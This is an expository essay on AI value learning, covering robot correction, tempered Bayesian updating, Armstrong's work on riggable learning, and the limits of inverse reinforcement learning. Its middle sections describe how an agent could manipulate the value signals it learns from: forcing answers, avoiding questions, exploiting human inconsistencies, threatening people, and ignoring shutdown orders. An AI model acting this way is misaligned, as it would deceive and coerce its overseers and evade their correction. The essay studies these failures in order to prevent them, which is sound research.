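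A low β can therefore come from a missing hypothesis, a clumsy movement or a wrong model of how people act. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing hypothesis from a wrong human model, and in general a person's values can't be separated from her irrationality by observing her behaviour alone. Each of the three causes is a reason to distrust the usual update, so the cause matters little for how much the robot should learn, but it matters a good deal for what the robot does next. If the person slipped, the robot can forget the correction, but if she was objecting to something it can't represent, it needs to find out what.

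The 2020 paper suggests that a robot handling an object jointly with a person could stop and ask for clarification, while one doing a task near a person could dismiss the correction and carry on. The second suggestion is risky because Carey's machine with the sign error did the same with a shutdown order: it treated the order as a random choice, learned nothing from it and continued. Milli and colleagues' robot becomes more obedient when it suspects a missing feature, which is a better response if the person may have a good reason for the correction. A robot can comply with a push without drawing any conclusion about the person's values.

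The method also becomes weaker as the hypothesis space grows. With three features, many demonstrations fit none of the robot's hypotheses, but with a very flexible objective, some hypothesis will fit nearly any single demonstration. The robot will then mistake a missing hypothesis for slight noise. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem whose only remedy is a larger and more varied set of demonstrations. A machine with a rich model of human values would have the same difficulty with protests it could attribute to confusion.

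### Learning more slowly from all the evidence

Statisticians have a more general way to discount evidence when a model may be false. They raise the likelihood, which is the probability of the data under each hypothesis, to a power η, called the learning rate:

new probability ∝ old probability × likelihood^η

This is Bayes' rule when η is 1, and the data count for less when η is below 1. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, proposed SafeBayes, which chooses η from the data. They tested it on a regression model that wrongly assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. As the data grew, ordinary Bayesian updating favoured ever more complicated models. SafeBayes tended to choose a small η in such cases and gave encouraging results.

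Slowing the updates can help an agent make better use of the hypotheses it has, but it does not add any. The machine that misjudged how often a person would stop it favoured a false hypothesis by 74 million to one after 100 trials. With η at 0.1, the odds would be only about 6 to one, but after 1,000 trials at the true rate they would be back to 74 million to one. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) shows more generally that where slowed and ordinary updating both settle, they settle on the same hypotheses, even if every hypothesis in the space is false and the space has infinitely many dimensions.

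The machine would avoid false certainty if η kept shrinking in inverse proportion to the number of trials. If η were 10 divided by the number of trials, for example, the odds would stay near 6 to 1 indefinitely. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) reports simulations in which some methods for choosing η shrink it at about this rate when the model is wrong. With SafeBayes, η instead approaches a constant whether the model is right or wrong, so SafeBayes would only delay the machine's false certainty.

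There is still no agreed way to choose η. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) notes that the existing methods reflect different goals. A recent proposal was to pick the η whose predictions best resemble the data, but *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that in a standard linear model with known noise, this check gives the same result for every η. According to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), a single η also can't in general correct the uncertainty about every parameter at once. A robot that knows nothing about distance from people may understand table height well, and a low η would slow its learning about both. The robot arm partly avoids this problem by judging each push separately.

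### Giving the robot the missing feature

Designers could try to avoid gaps by starting with a much larger hypothesis space. A neural network can learn an objective directly from the positions of the robot and the objects around it, with no list of features. Nonparametric methods let the number of features grow with the data. Some early nonparametric methods built new features by combining simpler ones, which designers still had to choose. A larger space is more likely to contain the true objective, but it contains many other objectives that fit the same demonstrations, so the robot needs far more data to tell them apart.

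People can also teach the robot the missing feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) introduced the *feature trace*, in which a person moves the robot's arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach "distance from the laptop", she starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away. Every position on the trace should have a higher feature value than the ones after it, so a trace of 31 positions gives the robot 465 comparisons.

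In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) connected this to the earlier work. When the estimated β falls below a threshold, the robot asks for traces, learns the new feature, and then returns to the push it could not explain. They compared the robot with a neural network that learned the objective from demonstrations. When one feature was missing, the robot's learned objective was closer to the true one, even though the network had more data. This held even when 12 non-experts taught the feature in a simulator and the network learned from expert demonstrations on a real arm. But the robot had no reliable advantage when it had to build its entire objective from features taught by non-experts. The researchers also told participants which feature to teach, whereas someone who wants the robot to make her comfortable may not know how to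 show it that with an arm movement.

Research in 2026 relies more on language. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, replace the single β with a separate β for each feature, because a person may concentrate on keeping a cup upright and forget about the laptop. In their model, a feature's effect on behaviour depends on the product of its weight and its β. When that product is near zero, the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the feature or wasn't paying attention to it. It therefore looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, names one that it is unsure about, and asks for more demonstrations.

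In a study with 12 people and a physical robot arm, the robot's objective improved slightly when it named the feature (by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1). The objective became slightly worse when the robot asked for demonstrations without guidance (by 0.018) or first showed what it had learned (by 0.016). After naming a feature, the robot assumed that people were attending to it and gave that part of their demonstrations more weight. Without this weighting, the advantage disappeared. This robot and the one in a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), choose from a list of features they already have, so neither can ask about something that is not on its list.

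*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that can extend a robot's list of features. A person types a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" and a language model writes code for the missing feature. The model can also broaden "laptop" to all electronic devices and remove features that don't matter. On simulated navigation tasks that needed all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99 out of 1, while a system that could only add features scored 0.69. FLEX also learned the right objective from corrections typed by 12 people combined with expert demonstrations on a real robot arm.

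FLEX depends on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones, which designers are also most likely to have left out. The experiments used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and a newer one would probably interpret corrections better. But it still could not infer a preference unique to one person if she has not mentioned it. She also has to see the robot do something wrong before she can correct it, so a missing feature will stay missing at least until it affects the robot's path.

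## Agents that influence what they learn about values

The household robots learned from whatever corrections people happened to give them. A more capable agent can influence which corrections it gets by choosing what to ask, whom to ask and when. If the answers determine its later goals, some will suit its present values better than others. Armstrong named this problem motivated value selection in 2015. The agent's present values influence which values it acquires, and it tends to favour ones that are easy to satisfy.

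An agent that learns by asking people questions could choose those whose answers it can predict, or wait to ask until they are tired. It could also exploit inconsistencies in human judgement. In the trolley problem, people react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto one person than to pushing someone in front of it, although the two choices are formally similar. An agent that generalises from examples could ask about whichever version leads to the principle it prefers. In extreme cases, it could threaten people, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

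### Cake or death

In Armstrong's example, borrowed from an Eddie Izzard sketch, an agent doesn't know whether people want cake or death and thinks the two equally likely. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It earns one point per cake if people want cake, or one point per death if they want death. It can also ask people which they want, and it will treat the answer as final.

If the agent scores its later actions by its current, equal weights, it makes the same mistake as the drone that delivered its sandwich without checking. Asking scores 1 and not asking scores 1.5, so it never asks. Dewey's rule fixes this by using the weights the agent will have at the end. Asking then scores 2 (half of 1 plus half of 3), so the agent asks.

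But this only works while the agent can't predict or control the answer. Suppose people do want cake. The options then look like this:

| What the agent does | What it makes | Score by Dewey's rule | Value to people who want cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks without knowing what people will say | One cake | 2 (expected in advance) | 1 |
| Asks, knowing that people will say "cake" | One cake | 1 | 1 |
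| Doesn't ask | Three deaths | 1.5 | 0 |
| Forces people to say "death" | Three deaths | 3 | 0 |

Once the agent has worked out that people will say "cake", it prefers not to ask, because the answer would commit it to making cakes and it can make only one. Instead, it causes three deaths while still formally undecided. If it can force people to say "death", it does so, and it would give up almost 1.5 points for the chance. If cakes had been easier to produce, the same agent would have strongly preferred to hear "cake".

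The fault lies in the evidence rule, P(U | h). The designers wrote it so that whichever product people name in a history, "cake" or "death", is the right one in that history. An agent that controls the answer therefore controls which product is right, even though it isn't wrong about any ordinary fact and knows exactly what people would say.

### A test for honest learning

An agent that follows Bayes' rule can't expect evidence to move a probability in a particular direction. If it expects to be more confident tomorrow, it should be more confident today. Armstrong proposes the same test for values, under the name "conservation of expected ethics":

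E[ P(U is right) after action a ] = P(U is right) now

This must hold for every utility function U and every action a. Asking an honest question meets the condition, because the probability of cake is equally likely to go to 1 or 0, so its average stays at one half. The agent that knows people will say "cake" violates it, because asking would raise the probability from one half to 1. To meet the condition, the agent would have to be certain of cake already. It would then bake one cake whether or not it asked, so it would gain nothing by avoiding the question.

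An agent can pass this test and still have a reason to avoid learning about values. Suppose it can make three of one product or one of the other, and will find out which is which before it acts. If it stays undecided about values, it makes three of the easy product and scores 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the right product is the hard one, it makes one of those and scores 1. It therefore has a reason to avoid the source, even though listening would leave the probability that cake is the right product at one half. Armstrong fixes this by requiring the equation to hold given any further fact. Given that cake is easy to make, listening would lower that probability from one half to zero, so the agent fails the stricter test. Armstrong left open how to build an agent that passes it, and whether it is too strict to be useful.

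### Rigged and influenced learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turn these ideas into two general definitions. For them, a learning process is any rule that gives each reward function R a probability, P(R | h), once the agent has been through a complete history h. The process is *unriggable* if, at every point along the way, the quantity

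Σₕ P(h | history so far, π) × Σ_R P(R | h) × R

is the same for every policy π. The inner sum is the average reward function that the agent holds at the end of history h. The outer sum averages this over all the histories that the policy might produce. An agent with an unriggable process can't shift the reward function it expects to end up with.

The process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on the environment, μ, and the agent's sole task is to find out which environment it is in:

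P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal, so the child would earn 10 points for pursuing it if it is the right career, but only 1 point for pursuing medicine if that is right. Whether the child can manipulate the outcome depends on what the parents would say.

| What the child believes about the parents | Riggable? | Influenceable? |
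|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on what | No | No |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | No | Yes |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Yes | Yes |

When the parents answer independently, the chance of hearing "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks, so the child can't rig the outcome. But suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The right career then depends on which parent the child asks, so no fact about the environment determines it in advance.

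Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that any unriggable process has the same expected reward functions, and therefore the same best policies, as some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of environments. But the matching process can be peculiar. In the example of the independent parents, if both would say "banker", the right reward function under that process is one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's, which neither parent recommended.

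This equivalence doesn't make unriggable processes safe. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play White or Black at chess, and the agent is to be rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can flip a switch that makes it want the other side to win. The chance that it ends up wanting White to win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still flips the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The process fails Armstrong's stricter test, because for a given result of the toss, the switch reverses which side the agent wants to win.

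An uninfluenceable process can also learn the wrong thing. *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's introduction to the 2020 paper, describes an agent that meets two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. If the agent asks a guard at random and believes the answer, it learns a real fact about the world, though possibly not what people want. If it first works out which guard is honest, it can rig the process, even though this approach seems more careful. When it is nearly sure that the honest guard would say "cake", it can avoid ever having to accept that answer by ending its investigation before it is certain.

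Another limit, which a commenter on the essay pointed out, is that an uninfluenceable learning process doesn't protect the teacher from the agent. For example, designers could fix the agent's goal from the start as making its teacher smile. The agent can't change this goal, so the learning process is uninfluenceable, but the agent still has a reason to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling.

### Giving up reward for certain

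A policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* if some other policy is certain to score higher under every reward function the agent might adopt. Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child asks her anyway, giving up a point only to change its reward function, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. Yet asking the father would have scored higher under both the banker reward function (10 instead of 9) and the doctor one (1 instead of 0).

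Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable learning process never sacrifices reward with certainty. If the process is riggable, some relabelling of its reward functions, such as exchanging or rescaling them, makes the best policy do so. An agent with a riggable process may therefore behave well with its present goals, but the same learning rule would lead it to throw away reward if it had different ones.

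They also trained agents on a small grid. One step north of the agent is money, worth 10 to a banker, and one step south is a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one step west, the mother is two steps east, and every turn reduces the reward by 0.1. A standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, and weights the two careers equally if it asks neither. A comparison agent aims for the career the mother would name, which counts as the correct answer in the experiment.

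| What the agent knows at the start | What the standard agent does | Score by its own rule | True score | Comparison agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each may say either, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
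| They agree, but on an unknown answer | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but it has to visit her before the answer counts. In the second, like the agent in cake or death, it avoids a question whose answer it knows and doesn't want. In the third, the learning process is unriggable but influenceable. The agent consults the more convenient parent and loses more than half of its true score, although by its own rule it scores slightly higher than the comparison agent.

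### The dispute over assistance games

Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argued that a machine in an assistance game could have a motive to manipulate people, even though it shares a reward function with the human and so seems to have no use for a false answer about that function. In the discussion that followed, Paul Christiano disagreed and doubted that anyone had seen an implementation that would manipulate people.

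Christiano's argument starts from the usual design assumption that a person's preferences are fixed before the machine does anything, and that they cause what she says. If the machine forces her to say "death", her answer doesn't depend on her preferences, so the machine learns nothing about them. In cake or death, forcing the answer then scores 1.5 instead of 3, while honestly asking someone whose answer is unknown still scores 2. If the machine can predict that she would freely say "cake", it is already certain that she prefers cake. Learning of this kind automatically passes Armstrong's test.

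Christiano thought that a machine would not deliberately manipulate people even if its model of them were wrong. Suppose its designers assume that anyone who claims to like death really does, and the machine could easily make someone say so. If the machine treats her claim as evidence of what she likes, it must not be accounting for its own influence on what she says, so it has no reason to use that influence. Christiano saw only two exceptions, and neither seemed to him like something designers would do. They might specify directly how the machine updates on what people say, without modeling how preferences lead to speech, or they might use a model in which the machine's actions help determine those preferences.

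Armstrong replied that most proposals for value learning let the machine influence the values it learns, and that nobody had yet offered a decent Bayesian alternative. Armstrong also gave an example in which a bad model of people leads to much the same behaviour. Someone threatens a person with a gun and orders her to say she is happy. An agent with a sensible model would conclude that she is lying, but an agent whose model assumes people are perfectly rational and truthful would conclude that she enjoys being threatened.

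Christiano is right that the machine in this example isn't trying to change what counts as good. It threatens her because it falsely believes she has always liked threats. This is a familiar result of misspecifying the human model, and passing Armstrong's test doesn't prevent it. Christiano's argument also doesn't rule out accidental influence, since a machine that doesn't notice its effect on people's answers may still sway them and then believe what they say.

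It is less clear whether designers would avoid the two exceptions. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a proposal for a reward function that adapts to the user. A neural network would compute the reward from the agent's interactions with its user and environment. If the user wanted to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and step count. The agent's behaviour therefore helps determine its reward, and the quoted description includes no fixed preferences underlying the user's replies. Unless designers add them, the agent may be able to steer its own goal.

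### When people's values change

Christiano's defence requires that people's values are fixed before the machine acts. But people form new values when they meet situations they have never considered, and a machine that talks to them every day may be partly responsible for those new values.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models a person's changing values with a family of reward functions, one for each set of values she might come to hold. The same event can be good by her present values and bad by her later ones, and the machine's actions can affect which values she has. Existing alignment techniques may then reward the machine for influencing her in questionable ways.

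Suppose an app can either keep showing a user the long articles she likes or gradually turn her into someone who prefers gossip.

| | Articles, with her taste unchanged | Gossip, with her taste changed |
|---|---|---|
| By her original taste | 5 | 1 |
| By her changed taste | 2 | 8 |

If the app scores each outcome by the taste she ends up with, it compares 5 with 8 and changes her taste. If it uses her original taste, it compares 5 with 1 and leaves her taste alone. The second rule keeps the app from giving her a taste for gossip, but with the same scores it would also deny her a year of piano lessons she would have been glad of. Requiring a change to score higher under both tastes would block the lessons too. No rule based only on these scores can allow the lessons and forbid the gossip, because the scores are the same in both cases.

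The 2024 paper compares eight ways of defining alignment in such cases. It finds that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical.

Designers could try to restore a fixed target by having the machine learn how a person's values would develop under each way it might treat her. Those facts may well be settled before the machine acts, so it could learn them without influencing them. But it would still need a rule for choosing among the values she might develop, and learning those facts does not provide one.

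### Making the agent indifferent

Armstrong's remedy extends utility indifference, which compensates a machine for being shut down, to changes of goal. When an agent with utility function u receives a signal to adopt v, its score becomes

v − E(v | the change happens) + E(u | the change is blocked)

plus a constant left over from earlier changes. The agent loses what it expects to achieve by its new values and gains what it would have expected by the old ones. For the second term to make sense, the signal has to pass through a random process with a tiny chance of blocking it permanently.

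In cake or death, the undecided agent expects a score of 1.5 if nothing changes. If people say "cake", its score becomes the number of cakes, minus 1, plus 1.5. If they say "death", its score becomes the number of deaths, minus 3, plus 1.5. The agent expects 1.5 either way, so it gains nothing by forcing or avoiding an answer. It still has a reason to bake after people say "cake", because otherwise its score would be only 0.5.

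Indifference also removes the agent's reason to ask honest questions. The ordinary value learner valued an honest question half a point more than silence, but the indifferent agent values the two equally. Designers could add a reward for learning. This would make the agent less than fully indifferent, although Armstrong argues that they could calculate by how much.

The agent also ignores values it doesn't hold yet. If it expects people to say "cake" tomorrow, it will still burn all its flour today if that serves its present values even slightly. Armstrong regards this as a necessary consequence of indifference. The agent may also neglect the mechanism that updates its values, or build other agents without one.

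### Learning what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues propose a different remedy, based on counterfactuals. They imagine an agent instructed to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope. The agent can't influence the function if somebody wrote it an hour ago, but if somebody is going to write it in an hour's time, the agent can write it first. Suppose instead that the agent must maximise the reward function that people would have written in an hour's time had they never switched the agent on. It then has nothing to gain by writing its own, because what it writes is no evidence of what people would have written.

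This works for any learning process. The designers choose a default policy, and the agent treats as right whatever it would have learned by following that policy:

P(R | μ) = Σₕ P(h | default policy, μ) × P(R | h)

The comparison agent on the grid worked this way, with a default policy of walking straight to the mother, so it could take the money at once when it knew she would say "banker".

The agent has to work out what people would have written if nobody had switched it on, so it depends on its model of people even more than an agent that can ask them. The answer may also be out of date, because people wouldn't have known what the agent has since discovered and might have written something they would now regret. Changing the default to include conversations with the agent would let people learn from it, but the designers would then have to decide in advance which conversations count as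 fair.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a more general drawback. If people can modify the learning process while the agent is running, it is almost certainly riggable. To make it uninfluenceable, designers must get a great deal right beforehand, including definitions of terms as simple as "asking" and "parent". But designers want machines that accept correction because they expect to make mistakes. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and modify.

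### When it pays to refine one's values

London and Mohseni's theorem on value refinement seems to support the opposite conclusion, since it shows that an agent should expect to gain by learning more about its values. They work in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, which treats acts, states and outcomes as propositions and gives each a probability and a utility. An agent can therefore split a vague option into more specific ones without leaving the framework.

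In one example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. At first they see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. On reflection, they realize that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. Suppose the arborist initially values "divide the orange" at 5. The arborist then realizes that this option covers two equally likely divisions, one worth 8 because it gives the arborist the seeds and one worth 2 because it doesn't. The average is still 5, but the arborist can now propose the division worth 8.

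In general, let reflection split option A into two versions with utilities u₁ and u₂, where q is the probability of the first version given A. The central assumption, called the refinement reflection principle, is that the agent's present valuation of A matches the average it expects after reflection:

U(A) now = E[ q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂ ]

The agent must also think that u₁ and u₂ might differ, and must not expect to find that A is impossible or certain. The basic theorem assumes that reflection doesn't itself reduce utility. If each round instead reduces utility by a fixed amount and the expected gains shrink towards zero, the agent should continue for as long as the next expected gain outweighs that loss.

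An agent that can rig its learning violates the reflection principle. In cake or death, the undecided agent values three deaths at 1.5. Before an honest question, it expects to value them at 3 or 0 with equal probability, which averages 1.5, so the principle holds. But it expects to value them at 0 if it knows that people will say "cake", and at 3 if it plans to force the answer "death". Neither equals 1.5. The theorem covers neither case, so an agent can turn down a free answer without contradicting the theorem. In one version, London and Mohseni also assume that the decision to reflect is not itself evidence, whereas an agent that decides to force an answer thereby learns what the answer will be.

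The theorem is also limited to agents that get clearer about commitments they already have, because London and Mohseni set aside experiences that transform an agent's preferences. Unlike the arborist, who wanted the seeds all along, the agent in the cake or death problem adopts whatever values people state.

A learner can satisfy the reflection principle and still be untrustworthy. The chess player values the outcome "White wins" at one half before the toss and, on average, at one half afterwards, whether or not it flips the switch. It therefore satisfies the principle for that outcome, yet it still arranges to be rewarded for losing.

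## Inferring values from people whose rationality is unknown

A machine that watches people without influencing them still has to interpret their behaviour. The usual technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain what a person does. This requires a human model, which may be wrong. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the machine cannot solve this problem by learning both the human model and the reward function from the same behaviour, however much it sees.

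They divide a person into two parts. The reward function, R, is how good each action is by her own standards. The *planner*, p, is whatever turns those rewards into behaviour, including her skills, habits and biases. Together they produce her policy, π:

p(R) = π

Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the machine already knows a person's policy π perfectly. It can predict everything she will do, so it has nothing more to learn by watching her. It still has to infer from π both her reward function R and her planner p, which maps rewards to behavior.

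### Three explanations for a cup of tea

Suppose a woman always orders tea and never coffee. At least three pairs of planner and reward function fit.

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What a helpful machine would bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Indifferent: orders tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |

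All three predict the same orders, so her orders can't be evidence for one over the others. Milder versions of the anti-rational pair are common, though the pair itself sounds absurd. Someone who smokes every day may want to smoke, or may want to stop and keep failing.

Mindermann and Armstrong's no-free-lunch theorem generalises this. For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. This holds because p can be the planner that produces π for every reward function. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

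Researchers already knew of other ambiguities in inferring rewards, but those are less serious. Doubling every reward, for example, changes neither a person's behaviour nor her preferences. Some other ambiguities disappear if the machine can watch a rational person in enough different environments. More environments don't help with the tea drinker, because an anti-rational planner picks the lowest reward in all of them.

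To show how much is at stake, Mindermann and Armstrong use *regret*, the reward a policy loses compared with the best policy available:

regret(π, R) = value of the best policy by R − value of π by R

A result that Everitt and colleagues published in 2017 applies here. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. Consider a reward function and its negative. Under the first, the machine's regret is the gap between the best policy and its own. Under the second, it is the gap between its own policy and the one that was worst under the first. These two gaps add up to the gap between the best and worst policies, which is the largest regret possible, so at least one of them must be half of it or more.

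If rewards range from −1 to 1, the largest possible regret over one drink is 2, from serving coffee to someone who rates tea at 1 and coffee at −1. A machine that always brings tea would have the same regret if the person's ratings were reversed. One that tosses a coin, ignoring everything it has seen the person do, has an expected regret of at most 1, which is the best guarantee available. This bound describes the worst case and does not predict how badly a machine would do.

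### Why simplicity does not pick out the true pair

Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and scientists choose among them by preferring simple ones. A machine could choose among planners and rewards in the same way. Mindermann and Armstrong measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object, and argue that this preference doesn't help.

Applying the planner p to the reward R yields the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. But a few lines of code can turn the policy into a pair that fits. One such pair combines the indifferent planner with rewards of zero. Another combines a planner that maximises immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. These "degenerate" pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit. A machine that adopted the first would conclude that the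 person wants nothing, while one that adopted the second would conclude that she wanted to make every mistake she made.

The preference for simplicity also can't separate a pair from its mirror image. If (p, R) fits, so does the pair that reverses both the planner and the rewards, which takes little more than two minus signs to write. If those signs add ten bits and the machine halves a pair's probability for every extra bit, the odds against the mirror image are about 1,000 to one. This helps only if the true pair is the one without the extra signs, and a planner that minimises penalties is as easy to program as one that maximises rewards.

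A weaker step in the argument is Mindermann and Armstrong's conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. If a person's behaviour comes from her values and her way of planning, the shortest description of it might include both, and the true pair would then be about as simple as any. They doubt this because the true pair must specify the exact extent of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, and the same person may change her mind when the questions come in a different order. A policy doesn't settle these disagreements, so the true pair would have to contain information beyond the policy.

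This conjecture is plausible but hard to prove, partly because complexity depends on the programming language. The mirror-image result holds without it and is enough to show that a machine can't infer what someone wants from simplicity alone.

### What the designers have to assume

People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, although the theorem applies to them too. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and that they didn't get from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. One example is that people usually get what they want when a choice is easy and familiar, which would rule out the anti-rational tea drinker. A few such assumptions might let a machine infer the rest from data.

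*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts the 2018 result and proposes a practical way round it. Researchers collect behaviour on tasks whose rewards they know or can label, and the machine learns from these examples to infer rewards from behaviour. If the tea drinker plays chess to win and makes sensible moves, she is probably not anti-rational. But somebody has to label her goal as winning, and the machine has to assume that she plans in cafés much as she does at chess.

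Economists have the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a person's choices depend on her rewards, her beliefs and how heavily she discounts the future, and that behaviour alone can't determine all three. Sometimes economists can treat the rewards as known, for example by assuming that a player serving in a game gets a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. This makes it easier to infer her beliefs.

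Stronger assumptions, if true, let the machine infer more. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a person who is still learning how to get what she wants. If the machine assumes only that her average regret shrinks to zero, it can work out her favourite action in each situation but, in general, nothing else about her preferences. If it assumes that she makes random mistakes of a particular kind, it can estimate her whole reward function with a known limit on the error.

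### Errors a value learner can tolerate

Since any model of human behavior will be partly wrong, it matters which errors are harmless. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) count a model as robust to an error if the reward function the machine learns is still guaranteed to be equivalent to the true one. Under the stricter of their two definitions of equivalence, both reward functions must rank all policies in the same order.

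A machine can misjudge how noisy a person's choices are and still rank her options correctly, if she fits the standard model of noisy rationality. As in the robot arm's human model, β measures how rational she is, and the odds that she picks one action over another are e^(β × difference in value). If her β is 1 and she values one job 2 points above another, she picks the first with odds of about 7.4 to one. A machine that wrongly assumes a β of 2 explains the same odds by a difference of 1 point. It halves every difference in value, which preserves the ranking but would matter if the machine had to weigh her wishes against someone else's.

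If the designers only need to get the best policy right, this model also tolerates any pattern of mistakes in which she takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. A model that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no mistakes.

A mistake about how much she discounts the future is more dangerous. Suppose someone finds a training course slightly unpleasant, at −0.5, and expects no benefit from it. She declines it a little more often than she accepts. She values a reward next year at 0.91 of the same reward now, but the machine assumes 0.90. It could then decide that the course costs her 90.5 now and brings her 100 next year, because

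−90.5 + 0.90 × 100 = −0.5

This explains her behaviour perfectly. But at her actual rate, the same rewards add up to −90.5 + 91 = +0.5, so they imply that she should take the course. An error of 0.001 in the rate would have the same effect if the amounts were ten times larger.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a nearly correct discount rate may not give a nearly correct ranking of policies, as Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that it would. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means the same ranking of policies, 1 means the opposite ranking, and 0.5 means that the two are nearly unrelated. However small the error in the discount rate, no standard model of behavior can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions, except in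 environments where actions make no difference.

The same is true if the machine is wrong about how the world works. Suppose a person walks on a slippery grid, where trying to step right is equally likely to move her straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Rewards of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal average 1, so she behaves just as she would if every rightward move were worth 1. On a grid that isn't slippery, a step right would be worth −1 under the first set of rewards and 1 under the second.

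These theorems describe the worst case. Concluding from someone's mild reluctance that a course has a downside of 90.5 and a benefit of 100 for her would be odd, and a prior that favoured small rewards would make that conclusion unlikely. Skalse and Abate (2024) acknowledge in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a narrower set of reward functions could exclude such cases, as long as it still contains the true one. They also cite experiments in which wrong human models caused large errors that shrank as the models improved. Better psychology therefore helps in practice, but a small error in the human model may still cause a large error in the inferred values.

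### Means taken for ends

People often choose something for what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, in which case the assistant should cook them more often, or she may dislike the taste and be eating them for her health, in which case it should look for healthier ice cream.

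A small confusion between the two can have severe effects. In one example, an agent moves between three states: waiting, a stepping stone and a goal. Waiting is worth 0 per step, the stepping stone −1 and the goal a large amount, here 20. When the agent tries to leave the waiting state, it reaches the stepping stone with a small probability, here 1%. It can then stay there or go on to the goal, which sends it back to waiting.

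The best policy is always to keep moving. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the machine's reward function mixes 90% of the true reward with 10% of each state's *value*, which also includes the rewards a person expects later.

| | Waiting | Stepping stone | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Value, relative to waiting | 0 | 18.6 | 19.8 |
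| 90% reward and 10% value | 0 | 0.96 | 19.98 |

The mixture barely changes the reward for the goal, but under it the agent earns 0.96 per step by staying on the stepping stone and only 0.21 by moving on. The agent therefore stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average. With these numbers, a mixture with just over 6% of value is enough to cause this.

The same confusion arises in a common method of learning rewards, in which people compare short clips of behaviour and the machine assumes that they prefer the clip with more reward in it. If people also consider where each clip leaves the agent, the machine counts the agent's future prospects as part of the reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people judge single-step clips this way, the machine learns the value function, up to a constant, rather than the reward. From longer clips, it learns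 a mixture of reward and value.

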